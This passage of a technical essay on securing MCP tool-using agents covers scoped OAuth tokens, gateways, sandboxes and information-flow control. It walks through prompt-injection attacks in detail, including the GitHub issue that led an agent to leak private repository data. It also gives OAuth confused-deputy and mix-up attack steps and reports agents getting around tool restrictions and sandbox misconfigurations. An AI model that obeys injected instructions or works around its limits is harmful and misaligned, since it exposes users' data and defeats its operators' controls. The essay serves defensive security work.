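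The results on useful work are more informative. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 87% of runs with PORTICO and 97% with a fixed allowlist. With only their starting permissions and no way to request more, they completed 21%. In a separate set of 42 runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 with a version whose permissions didn't expire. Some permissions ended too early, some contracts provided no way to renew them, and some models didn't request new ones. The main model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, is fairly small, and a stronger one might request them more reliably.

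A company should make a permission expire when the work it covers is complete, and provide a trusted way to renew it. A refund permission, for example, could cover one call to `refund_customer` for ticket 4127, with a maximum of $40, and end when the refund goes through. It should also end after a set time in case the agent never uses it.

If the model sends two refund calls at once, both could pass the check before the first uses up the permission. Santos-Grueiro notes that the software must either process overlapping calls in order or check the permission again immediately before the action takes effect.

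### Asking a person

Approval prompts suit calls that a rule can't settle, such as a refund above the normal limit. How much they protect depends on whether people read them, and there is little evidence about that.

Shi and colleagues tested simulated users, not real ones. 1.0% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded when the user approved every expansion, and none succeeded when the user reviewed carefully. The zero partly reflects their assumption that a careful reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any malicious address. Real employees probably fall somewhere between these two simulated users.

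Progent suggests a way to ask the user for approval less often. The user approves a change to the rules once, and calls that fit the new rules then run without further approval. Only 6% of its policy changes added permissions and needed approval. This saves the user's attention for the decisions that matter, but each approval covers more calls.

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if it leaves out the important part of the call. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, Cursor's dialog didn't show the stolen key that the call contained. A refund prompt should show the customer, the ticket and the amount. The host should build the prompt from the call itself, because a summary written by the model could repeat an attacker's false explanation. The approval should apply only to the exact inputs shown, so that the model can't get approval for a $40 refund and then send $400.

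The support company should keep the recipient rule even though a person sends each draft, because the rule works the same way no matter how busy the day is.

### Other routes to the same effect

A call-time check covers only the calls that go through it. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Ben Greenberg retells a conference story from Michael Forrester of Accenture about an employee who wanted an agent to send email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook with the employee's access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude working around restrictions, for example by using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool.

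Greenberg recommends starting from an action and listing every way the agent could perform it. To send email, an agent might use an MCP tool, a script, a browser where the user is already logged in, or an access token stored on the machine. Each method may present a different identity to the mail service. An MCP call can carry an app's limited permissions, while a script or browser usually has all of the user's permissions.

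Blocking `delete_everything` at the gateway therefore achieves little if the support agent also has a shell and a token for the mailbox, because it could send the same request directly to the mail provider. The support agent doesn't need a shell, a browser or a tool for arbitrary web requests, so the company should remove all three and keep tokens out of the agent's reach. A coding agent can't work without a shell, so it needs other limits. The surest limit is at the mail service, which can refuse the action however the request arrives.

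The published systems have the same gap. Santos-Grueiro excludes shell, network and file access that doesn't pass through PORTICO from its guarantees. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its servers without any change to the agent, but it then can't check the agent's built-in tools. To cover those, a developer has to add Progent to the agent's code.

### Limits on a local server

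A server on the user's own machine can also act without any tool call. Its code normally runs with the user's rights, so it can read the user's files as soon as it starts and send them anywhere. The host registers only a harmless call to a permitted tool, or no call at all.

Only the operating system, or a sandbox that relies on it, can stop this. Suppose the support company installed a local version of the ticket server. It could run the server under a separate account or in a container, with these limits:

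- The server can read its own program files and write to one working folder.
- It can connect to `tickets.example.com` and to no other address.
- It can't start other programs.
- It receives the ticket system's credential and no others.

If the server then tried to read the user's private keys, the operating system would block it, even if a poisoned description had misled the model and the user had approved the call. The company can't impose these limits on a remote server, because the server's operator controls the machine, but it can still impose them on the agent.

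A sandbox is too coarse to replace the call-time check. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a sandbox confined a coding agent to its project folder and blocked some network access, yet the agent broke the task's rules in 86% of runs. The sandbox allowed access to many of the things the agent wasn't supposed to touch. A sandbox that lets the ticket server reach `tickets.example.com` also can't distinguish a call to `read_ticket` from one to `refund_customer`.

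Sandboxes also have configuration mistakes, and models can find them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models used several such mistakes during internal tests, without compromising any system outside the sandbox. Anthropic now also runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A company with a simpler setup can at least test its sandbox by trying to open a forbidden file and a forbidden address from inside it, and repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

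## Attaching credentials to servers and tools

If the policy filter and the call-time check both fail, a call to `delete_everything` can reach the mail server. The server will still refuse it if the access token sent with the call doesn't permit deletion.

The company's policy determines what the agent may do, but the vendor's server has no access to that policy and accepts calls based on the token alone. If the policy allows refunds but the token doesn't, the agent's refund calls fail and somebody notices. A token that permits more than the policy causes no errors, so the mismatch can last for months.

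### How a client gets a token

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization optional. Its *Authorization* (2026) sets OAuth-based rules for servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local server that exchanges messages directly with the host should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings a program receives when it starts.

In OAuth, an authorization server logs the user in and issues the tokens. It may belong to the operator of the MCP server or to another company. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `tickets:read`.

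When the support agent's host first connects to the ticket server, the exchange goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The ticket server refuses it with the status code 401 and gives the address of a metadata document. It should also list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client reads the document, which names the authorization server, and then fetches that server's own metadata. The metadata must contain the same issuer (the authorization server's identifying address) that the client used to find it. Otherwise the client must reject it.
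3. The client identifies itself. If the company has registered it in advance, it uses that registration. If not, it can give a web address where it publishes its name and the redirect addresses at which it accepts replies.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request contains a hash of the secret, the scopes and the address of the ticket server.
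5. The user logs in and approves the request on a consent page.
6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived authorization code.
7. The client sends the code and the random secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again.
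8. The client repeats its first request with the access token in a header, and includes the token in every later request.

The random secret is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code in step 6 can't redeem it without the secret. A client must stop if the authorization server's metadata doesn't show PKCE support.

Dynamic client registration, an older way to handle step 3, lets any program register itself with the authorization server immediately. The July 2026 revision deprecates it, although clients can still use it with older authorization servers.

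A hostile MCP server controls some of the addresses the client fetches in step 2, and can misuse them just as it can external schema references. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such an address could be the internal one where cloud computers get their credentials. A host or gateway on the company's servers should therefore require HTTPS for these requests and block private addresses.

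### Binding a token to one server

A token's audience is the server for which the authorization server issued it. The client specifies the audience in a parameter named `resource`, which it must include when it asks for the user's approval and again when it redeems the code:

```text
resource=https://tickets.example.com
scope=tickets:read
```

The ticket server and the mail server must each reject any token that was not meant for it. Then an attacker who takes over the ticket server can't use the support agent's ticket token on the mail server.

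This works only if the authorization server supports the parameter. Clients must send it either way, but an authorization server that ignores it may issue tokens that don't identify a particular server. The audience also limits only where a token works, so the token can still be used at the ticket server for every call its scopes permit.

### Asking for more scopes later

A client should request only the scopes it needs, but a general-purpose client has no information about what each vendor's scopes mean. It therefore requests the scopes listed in the server's first refusal. If the refusal lists none, the client requests everything in the metadata field `scopes_supported`, which should contain only the minimum for basic use. A vendor that publishes its full catalog there will cause new clients to request every permission the vendor offers, including deletion. *Security Best Practices* lists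 publishing the full catalog among the common mistakes.

Suppose an employee who may issue refunds uses an agent whose token has only the `tickets:read` scope. When the agent calls `refund_customer`, the ticket server should answer with status code 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the name of the missing scope. The client can then start a new authorization, in which the user approves the extra permission, and retry the call. The specification calls this step-up authorization.

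The new request should cover the old scopes as well as the missing one:

```text
requested scopes = scopes requested before ∪ scopes needed now
```

Without this rule, the client could lose `tickets:read` when it gained `tickets:refund`. The drawback is that tokens accumulate scopes. After one refund, the agent can use its token to refund any ticket until the token expires, and the flow has no step that removes a scope after use. PORTICO addresses this problem by ending permissions. A gateway could handle it here by keeping a separate refund token that it attaches to one approved call and then discards.

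A malicious ticket can also trigger a step-up request by leading the model to call a tool that needs a stronger scope. The employee may then see a genuine consent page from a familiar vendor and click "approve". The host should compare the requested scope with the company's policy before opening the browser. For a scope that permits deletion, the support agent's host should treat the 403 as final.

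### When one scope covers several tools

A vendor's permissions can be too coarse to filter the tool list, and the agent's token then has the same weakness. Suppose the two vendors offer these four scopes:

| Scope | Tools it permits | Which of these the support agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| `mail:read` | Mail `search`, `list_labels` | Both |
| `mail:modify` | `create_draft`, `delete_everything` | `create_draft` |
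| `tickets:read` | Ticket `search`, `read_ticket` | Both |
| `tickets:refund` | `refund_customer` | None |

The agent needs the first three scopes for its five visible tools, but those scopes also permit a sixth, `delete_everything`. If the filter fails, this mail vendor's token won't block a call to that tool, unlike the token in the opening example. The ticket vendor's token would still block a call to `refund_customer`.

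The company can ask the vendor for a scope that covers only drafts. Until it gets one, a gateway can hold two mail tokens, one with `mail:read` for searches and another with `mail:modify` that it attaches only to calls to `create_draft`. The gateway then enforces the limit instead of the vendor's server, so a bug in the gateway could still expose the mailbox.

Many servers don't distinguish reading from writing. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes all-or-nothing access as typical. It also reports that some organizations share one token among all employees, so the logs show every action under the same identity, and replacing the token means updating every user's settings. Access is also hard to restrict when a tool is very general. Snowflake's official server offered a tool, `execute_sql`, that accepts any database query, so a scope for that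 tool would do little to limit what the agent can do, and the practical limit is the database account's rights.

### Passing a client's token to another service

Many MCP servers do their work by calling some other service. Suppose the ticket vendor uses a payment company to send refunds, and its developers take a shortcut:

1. The client sends the ticket server a token that the payment company issued for its own service.
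2. The ticket server accepts the token without checking its audience.
3. The ticket server copies the token into its request to the payment company.
4. The payment company finds the token valid and pays the refund.

This is token passthrough. It appears to work, which is probably why developers do it, but the payment company's log may then show the request as coming from the client instead of the ticket server. Someone who steals a payment token from an unrelated application can also send it to the ticket server and use that server as a relay. An attacker who compromises the ticket server gets tokens that may permit far more than refunds.

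The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the practice. The ticket server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. To call the payment company, it must use a separate token from the payment company's authorization server. The client must not send an MCP server any token that didn't come from that server's own authorization server.

### The consent cookie and the proxy

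Getting a separate token fixes passthrough, but the second authorization creates an opening of its own. Suppose the mail server is a proxy, which offers MCP tools and passes the work to a large email provider. The proxy identifies itself to the provider with one fixed client ID, whichever user or application is behind the request. It also lets MCP clients register dynamically. An attacker can exploit this combination as follows:

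1. An employee connects the support agent in the normal way and approves the proxy on the provider's consent page.
2. The provider sets a cookie in the employee's browser to record that approval.
3. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address that the attacker controls.
4. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts an authorization for this new client.
5. The employee clicks the link. The provider receives the cookie along with the familiar client ID, and skips the consent page.
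6. The provider returns a code to the proxy. The proxy then creates its own code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker redeems that code for an access token and can use the mail server as the employee.

The employee has only clicked a link. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker prepared the request and knows the random secret. The proxy is a confused deputy, since it uses the employee's approval on behalf of a client that the employee never approved.

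The proxy must therefore show its own consent page for each new client before it sends the browser to the provider. The page must show the client's name, the scopes and the redirect address, and the proxy must store each user's decision separately for each client. The redirect address in a request must exactly match the registered one. The proxy must also set a random `state` value that ties the provider's reply to the same browser, but only after the user approves. Setting it earlier could let an attacker craft a link that bypasses the consent page.

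Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 live servers for this and related flaws and found at least one flaw in each. Of these servers, 81 also acted as a client of another service. Anonymous registrants could use any redirect address on 114 servers, and 72 servers didn't show the user where the authorization code would go. PKCE was optional or weakened on 81 servers.

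That last result sounds worse than it is, partly because the researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration and left out those that avoid its risks. Accepting any redirect address also doesn't compromise a server by itself, because the attacker still has to get a user to follow a link and usually to approve something. Still, the researchers obtained nine official vulnerability identifiers, seven of them for open registration. They tested before the July revision deprecated dynamic registration, but servers that offer it won't disappear quickly.

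### Mixing up two authorization servers

A host that connects to many MCP servers also deals with many authorization servers, and one of them may be hostile. Suppose an employee adds a free translation server, which an attacker runs, to a host that already uses the mail server:

1. The employee starts to log in to the translation server, so the client expects a reply from the attacker's authorization server.
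2. The attacker's authorization server redirects the browser to the mail vendor's authorization server, with a request in the client's name.
3. The employee sees the mail vendor's genuine login page and approves.
4. The mail vendor's authorization server sends the client a code for the mailbox.
5. The client treats the code as the reply it was expecting, and sends it to the attacker's authorization server along with the PKCE secret.
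6. The attacker redeems the code with the mail vendor and gets a token for the mailbox.

PKCE fails in this case because the client itself hands over the secret. The `resource` parameter doesn't help either, because the request passes through the attacker's server before it reaches the mail vendor's.

To prevent a mix-up, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. The authorization server that replies should include its own issuer in a parameter named `iss`. The client must compare the two character by character before it sends the code anywhere. In the example, it recorded the attacker's issuer but receives the mail vendor's, so it stops after step 4.

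The Agentic AI Foundation lists this check among clients' new duties in the July 2026 revision. However, the specification only recommends that authorization servers send the parameter. If the mail vendor's authorization server doesn't send it, the client has nothing to compare and the attack still works. The specification says a later revision is expected to make the parameter mandatory. Until then, a server allowlist gives some protection by keeping the employee from adding the translation server.

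A related rule protects the credentials that a client uses to identify itself. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires a client to store these credentials under the issuer that supplied them and never use them with any other issuer. Without this rule, a compromised ticket server could change its metadata to name the attacker's authorization server, and the client might send its stored secret to that server. When the authorization server changes, the client must register again. A client that an administrator registered by hand should show an error instead. A client that identifies itself with a web address can keep using that address, because it isn't secret.

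### How many servers use OAuth

These protections apply only to connections that use OAuth, and many servers don't use it. The most quoted figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey of 5,205 open-source repositories by the security company Astrix. It found that 88% of servers needed credentials, 53% relied on static ones (API keys or personal access tokens that rarely change), and only 8.5% used OAuth.

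Astrix sells products that manage such credentials, and it announced one of them in the survey. The method was also rough. A language model read each project's README file, not its code, and couldn't determine the type of credential for 26.4% of the servers. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the survey covered fewer than the 5,200 servers usually cited. But OAuth would still be a minority choice even if every server with an unknown credential type used it.

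Newer studies have looked at servers that are reachable over the internet:

| Study | Sample | OAuth | Static key or token | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, 2025 | README files of 5,205 repositories | 8.5% | 53% | Not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.5% | 29.0% | 40.6% |
| *Exposed by Design*, 2026 | 414 internet-facing servers | 8.2% | No separate figure | No separate figure |

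*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of its 414 servers lacked OAuth. Across a larger pool of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools for running operating-system commands without a credential. Zhou and colleagues examined some of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one was an internal customer database where anyone could query more than 5,000 records.

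The rise from 8.5% to 30.5% isn't a trend, because open-source projects often run on the user's own machine, while the newer studies examined only remote servers. The newer studies' results also differ, presumably because each study found its servers differently. A company learns more from checking how its own vendors handle credentials than from any of these averages.

### Where the secret is kept

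An API key has to be stored somewhere, and so does an OAuth refresh token. The usual places differ in which programs can read them:

| Where the secret is | What can read it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file or environment variable | Often any program that runs as the user, including the agent's own tools | The secret itself |
| The host's secure store, or a vault | The host, and whatever it passes the secret to | The secret, while a local server is using it |
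| A gateway | The gateway | Calls that the gateway permits |

**Configuration files** are the most common place to store credentials and the least secure. In Astrix's survey, 79% of API keys reached the server through environment variables. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) identifies insecure configuration files as one of two main ways long-term keys get to servers and can be stolen. *MCP-38* (2026) describes a code-formatting server that reads the user's source files as expected but also searches the surrounding folders for files with passwords. An audit in *Caging the Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents in healthcare, found credentials in startup scripts, in project folders and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

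**A secure store** keeps the secret encrypted and releases it only when a program needs it. This protects the secret from other programs better than from the server that uses it. For example, the tool that Astrix released with its survey fetches a local server's secret from a vault when the server starts, so no configuration file contains it. But the tool then puts the secret in the server's environment variables, where malicious code in that server can read it.

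A gateway can keep credentials hidden from the agent. The model chooses a tool and its inputs, and the gateway checks the call before it adds the credential and forwards the request. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the agent refers to a credential by a placeholder, which the gateway replaces after authorizing the call. *CapSeal* (2026) also separates requesting an action from using the credential to carry it out. If the support agent bypasses such a gateway, it has no token to send to the mail server.

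The gateway should insert a secret only where the server expects it, such as in the authorization header. If it replaced placeholders anywhere in a call, instructions in a malicious ticket could lead the model to write a placeholder in the body of a draft, and the gateway would replace it with the real key.

Hiding the credential also doesn't stop the agent from misusing it through the gateway. An attacker who controls the support agent can't copy the mail token but can still make any call the gateway allows. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* therefore limits the destinations, size and rate of requests, and the support agent still needs the recipient rule for `create_draft`.

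### Exchanging one token for another

A gateway often has to convert one kind of authority into another. For example, an employee may be logged in to the company's systems while the agent needs access to a database. Token exchange, an OAuth standard, lets a client give an authorization server one token and receive a different one with its own audience and scopes. It is the proper alternative to passthrough because each service gets a token meant for it.

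Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a gateway that a large company uses in front of dozens of its own MCP servers. When an agent acts for an employee, it exchanges the employee's token for one that identifies both of them. For the support agent, the main fields might be:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-318",
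  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The field `sub` identifies the employee, and `act` identifies the agent acting for that employee. A log built from these tokens can show which agent issued a refund and on whose behalf. If one agent delegates to another, each exchange adds another `act` inside the last. According to Kumar and colleagues, the most common mistake is to check the first token against the wrong audience. That token belongs to the agent's application, so its audience isn't yet the gateway.

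Some systems accept only a shared service account, which belongs to an application rather than a person. If the payment system works this way and an employee asks the agent for a refund, the gateway must identify the employee and check that they may act through the service account before it attaches the account's key. Otherwise, anyone who could reach `refund_customer` would get all the rights of that account. A scheduled job has no employee behind it, so the gateway gives it a service account and never a token that represents a person.

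The gateway leaves finer decisions to the system behind it. For example, it checks whether an employee may reach the ticket server, but the ticket system decides which tickets that employee may read. Kumar and colleagues report from experience and give no measurements of attacks or errors. Their design also requires servers to run the company's own software for verifying the gateway's tokens. The support company's vendors don't run such software, so its gateway would have to store tokens that the vendors issued.

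### Authorization managed by the company

With ordinary OAuth, each employee approves each server separately. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, the MCP extension that lets a company's identity provider control access to servers, replaces those approvals with a chain of exchanges:

1. The employee logs in to the host through the identity provider, which gives the client an ID token, a signed statement of who the employee is.
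2. The client returns the ID token to the identity provider and asks for access to the ticket server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, for example whether the employee belongs to the support team. If the policy permits access, it issues a second signed statement, called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant).
4. The client presents the ID-JAG to the ticket vendor's authorization server, which verifies it and issues an ordinary access token.

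An ID-JAG is valid for only one authorization server. Atlassian, which supports the method for its own MCP server, points out that the vendor's authorization server keeps control of the access tokens. Claude was the first product to implement the extension, according to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. Employees get access in Claude through the groups they already belong to.

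Employees no longer see a consent page for each server, so they are less likely to get used to clicking through without reading. They also lose the chance to notice an excessive request, so the administrator has to review the scopes. The vendor still defines those scopes, so if `mail:modify` covers deletion, a token with that scope allows deletion however the client obtained it.

When an employee leaves, an administrator can withdraw access in one place. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes this as immediate. The identity provider can refuse new requests at once, but an access token the vendor has already issued may keep working until it expires, unless the vendor cancels it. That is a good reason to ask for tokens that last minutes rather than days.

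### The gateway as a single target

A gateway that holds every credential is also the most attractive target for anyone trying to steal them. In Kumar and colleagues' design, the gateway handles logins, checks, logs and stored tokens for the whole workforce. An attacker who breaks into it could act as any employee on any connected server, whereas breaking into a laptop gives them just that employee's access. A gateway outage also cuts off every agent at once.

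Commercial hosting creates the same dependence on a larger scale. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 servers from two public registries and reached 76. Of the 56 hosted on the Smithery platform, 53 required a login through its central gateway, compared with 10 of 20 servers from the official registry that required any login. Central hosting seems to make authentication more common, although operators who care about security may also be more likely to choose such a platform.

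In the same sample, 65 of the 76 servers (85.5%) were on Cloudflare's network. Smithery supplied most of the servers, so this share depends heavily on the choice of registries and isn't a reliable estimate of Cloudflare's share of all MCP servers.

Sohail also points out that requiring logins makes tools harder to inspect. An outside scanner couldn't read the tool definitions of 63 of the 76 servers because they required a token. A company that wants to inspect a server's tools before admitting it therefore needs a credential, and should use a test account with no real data.

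The support company can reduce what a thief would gain from its gateway by storing tokens separately for each employee and server, encrypting them, and keeping the encryption keys on another system. It should also leave `tickets:refund` out of the support agent's tokens, since a stolen token can't issue refunds if the vendor never granted that scope. The company should monitor the `mail:modify` token most closely, because whoever steals it can call `delete_everything` directly, bypassing the filter and the call-time check.

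## When permitted tools are dangerous together

The controls so far check one server, one tool or one call at a time. A set of tools can pass every check and still let an outsider steal data, because the theft combines several tools that each have a legitimate use. For example, the recipient rule for `create_draft` doesn't stop the agent from following instructions in a customer's malicious ticket and putting other people's messages in the reply.

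### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, such as text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

An attacker puts an instruction where the agent will read it, the model uses the agent's access to fetch private data, and a tool sends the data to the attacker. The theft fails if any one of these steps is blocked. The instruction usually arrives in a tool's result, such as the text of a ticket, so a review of the tool definitions won't find it.

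Here is how the support agent's five visible tools compare with a possible new one, `send_message`, which sends an email immediately:

| Tool | Reads private data | Brings in outsiders' text | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail `search` | Yes | Yes, since anyone can email the company | No |
| `list_labels` | Hardly | No | No |
| `create_draft` | No | No | No, a person sends the draft |
| Ticket `search` | Yes | Yes | No |
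| `read_ticket` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `send_message` | No | No | **Yes** |

The five current tools give the agent private data and untrusted content, but no direct way to send anything to an outsider. However, every call sends its inputs to the server's operator, so a query to the ticket `search` reaches the ticket vendor. Willison points out that an agent can also leak data by loading an image from a web address or by giving the user a link to click. The company should therefore stop its host from automatically loading images in the model's answers.

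Suppose the mail vendor now adds `send_message`. Its description is accurate, and a reviewer who considered the tool by itself would probably approve it. But a malicious ticket could lead the model to search the mailbox for other customers' messages and email them to the attacker before anyone noticed. The same tool would be much safer in an agent that reads only the company's own product manuals.

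MCP makes such sets easy to assemble because users combine servers from different operators. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and found 1,062 tools (8.7%) that an attacker could use in a chain of this kind. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrates an attack using a weather server and a banking server, and notes that users have no easy way to set boundaries between servers.

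### The GitHub case

A single server can also meet all three conditions. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on May 26, 2025, describes an attack through GitHub's official MCP server:

1. The attacker opened an issue in a user's public repository, as anyone on GitHub can, and included instructions for an AI agent.
2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.
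3. The agent read the issue, followed the instructions and collected information from the user's private repositories.
4. It put this information in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The researchers used demonstration repositories, so there was no real victim. They stress that the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server.

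The controls from earlier sections would have had very different effects:

| Control | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|
| Server allowlist or signature | None, because the user intended to connect to this server |
| Description scan or pinning | None, because the tool definitions were honest and unchanged |
| Read-only mode | Prevents the pull request |
| Limit on the repository named in each call | Keeps the agent out of the private repositories |
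| Token for the public repository only | Makes GitHub refuse the private repositories |
| Approval of each call | Works only if the user reads the prompts |

Claude Desktop asked for approval by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

A fixed limit on repositories requires someone to know in advance which one the task concerns. Invariant Labs proposes a more flexible rule that allows one repository per session. The agent can start with any repository, but the software blocks any later call that names a different one. This would have stopped the attack, but it also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories. Since the rule covers only GitHub's tools, it wouldn't protect a mailbox on another server.

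In another demonstration, the danger came from combining tools of different origins. According to the Model Context Protocol project's blog post on annotations, researchers put malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent could read the event through an MCP calendar server and act on it with a tool for running code on the user's machine. An unrestricted code-execution tool can both read private files and send them out, so combining it with any source of outsiders' text is dangerous. A reviewer who examined only the calendar server would have had no reason to reject it.

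### Forbidding a combination

The simplest remedy is to test the whole visible set. The company records which of the three conditions each tool meets, and the policy filter rejects any set that meets all three:

```text
c(t) = the conditions that tool t meets

reject the visible set V if
    union of c(t) for all t in V = {private, untrusted, send}
```

Adding `send_message` to the support agent's tools completes the dangerous combination. The company can leave that tool out and keep `create_draft`, or give `send_message` to a separate agent that never reads tickets or mail. The separate agent must not receive free text from the support agent, because that text could contain the malicious instruction.

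The test has to include the host's built-in tools, such as a web browser, and any data that tools have already returned in the session. If the host removed `read_ticket` after the model had used it and then added `send_message`, the ticket's text would still be in the model's context.

This rule holds even if the model obeys every malicious instruction, which is a major advantage over products that try to recognize attacks. Willison mentions claims that such products catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade by the standards of web security.

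But the rule addresses only data theft. A malicious ticket can still cause damage through `delete_everything` without the agent reading private data or sending anything out. The company therefore needs another rule that keeps destructive tools and payments away from agents that read outsiders' text. A ban on combinations also blocks harmless messages, because it depends on which tools the agent has, regardless of what the agent has read.

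### Tracking what the agent has read

Information-flow control takes account of what the agent has read. The host attaches labels to data and checks them before each consequential call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for whether data is trusted and another for who may read it. When the model combines data, the result gets the more restrictive labels:

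```text
trusted combined with untrusted = untrusted
readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

The host could then apply either of two rules to `send_message`. A trust rule permits a send only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision. A reader rule permits it only if every recipient may read all the data in the message. Suppose customer A wrote ticket 4127, and the host labels anything the model writes according to everything in its context:

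| Event | Context | Who may read all of it | Any send, under the trust rule | Send to A, under the reader rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for a reply to the ticket | Trusted | Anyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent reads the ticket | Untrusted | A and the support team | Needs approval | Allowed |
| The agent also reads customer B's email | Untrusted | The support team | Needs approval | Needs approval |
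| The host starts a new session | Trusted | Anyone | Allowed | Allowed |

The trust rule would require approval for almost every reply to a ticket. The reader rule allows an ordinary reply but catches the message that would disclose B's email to A. The ticket can still influence what the agent writes to A, for example by getting it to promise a refund. Costa and colleagues note that a reader rule limits the effect of a prompt injection but does not prevent the injection.

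Developers can already try this method. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version for the company's Agent Framework, a library for building agents. In its example, which closely resembles the GitHub case, a planted issue contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents in a public comment. When the agent reads the issue, the context is labeled untrusted, and when it reads the file, the context is also labeled private. Because the comment tool accepts only public data, the framework then either blocks the comment or asks a person to decide, showing which label caused the problem.

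The context stays untrusted for the rest of the session, so one ticket can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, reduce these restrictions by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the tools.

### CaMeL

In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. If a step requires reading untrusted text, a second, quarantined model does that and returns a value to the interpreter. For the support agent, a plan might look like this:

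```python
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
name   = quarantined_model("Which customer is this about?", ticket)
mails  = mail_search(name)
reply  = quarantined_model("Summarize the delivery history", mails)
send_message(to=customer_on_file(4127), body=reply)
```

The ticket can't add a step to this program, because the planning model never reads the ticket. But a malicious ticket from A could make the quarantined model return B's name, which would put B's messages in the reply. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program tries to call `send_message`, CaMeL checks the call against a policy and blocks it, because A may not read data from B's messages.

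With this design, the agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads. If the ticket is about a billing error, the program still summarizes the delivery history. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticizes the choice of Python, whose dynamic features make it hard to prove in advance how data will move through a plan.

### FIDES and its successor

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner, a language model, only their names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model process it. It can also read the variable's contents, but then its context becomes untrusted. A safer choice is to ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a ticket requests a refund. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may allow the planner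 to act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With policy checks, no real attack succeeded, even against an ordinary agent that hid nothing. However, the researchers had labeled every data field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, so no attack could arrive in a field that was wrongly labeled as trusted.

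The percentages of tasks completed without an attack show the benefit of hiding the text:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o often had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, and a current one would probably lose less performance.

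These figures count a task as failed if it needs a person's approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison is unfair because many real agents already ask for approval before any consequential call. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the model about the labels and rules so it can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of AgentDojo tasks and needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the whole benchmark, compared with 75.7% and 36.8 approvals for FIDES.

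Prudentia can also have a person approve a piece of text instead of each call that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, one approval covers all ten. This saves effort, but if the person overlooks a malicious instruction in the email, the agent can act on it without further approval.

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that tool definitions are trustworthy, so they don't address tool poisoning. None of the results above come from tests on MCP tools.

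### PACE, tested on MCP benchmarks

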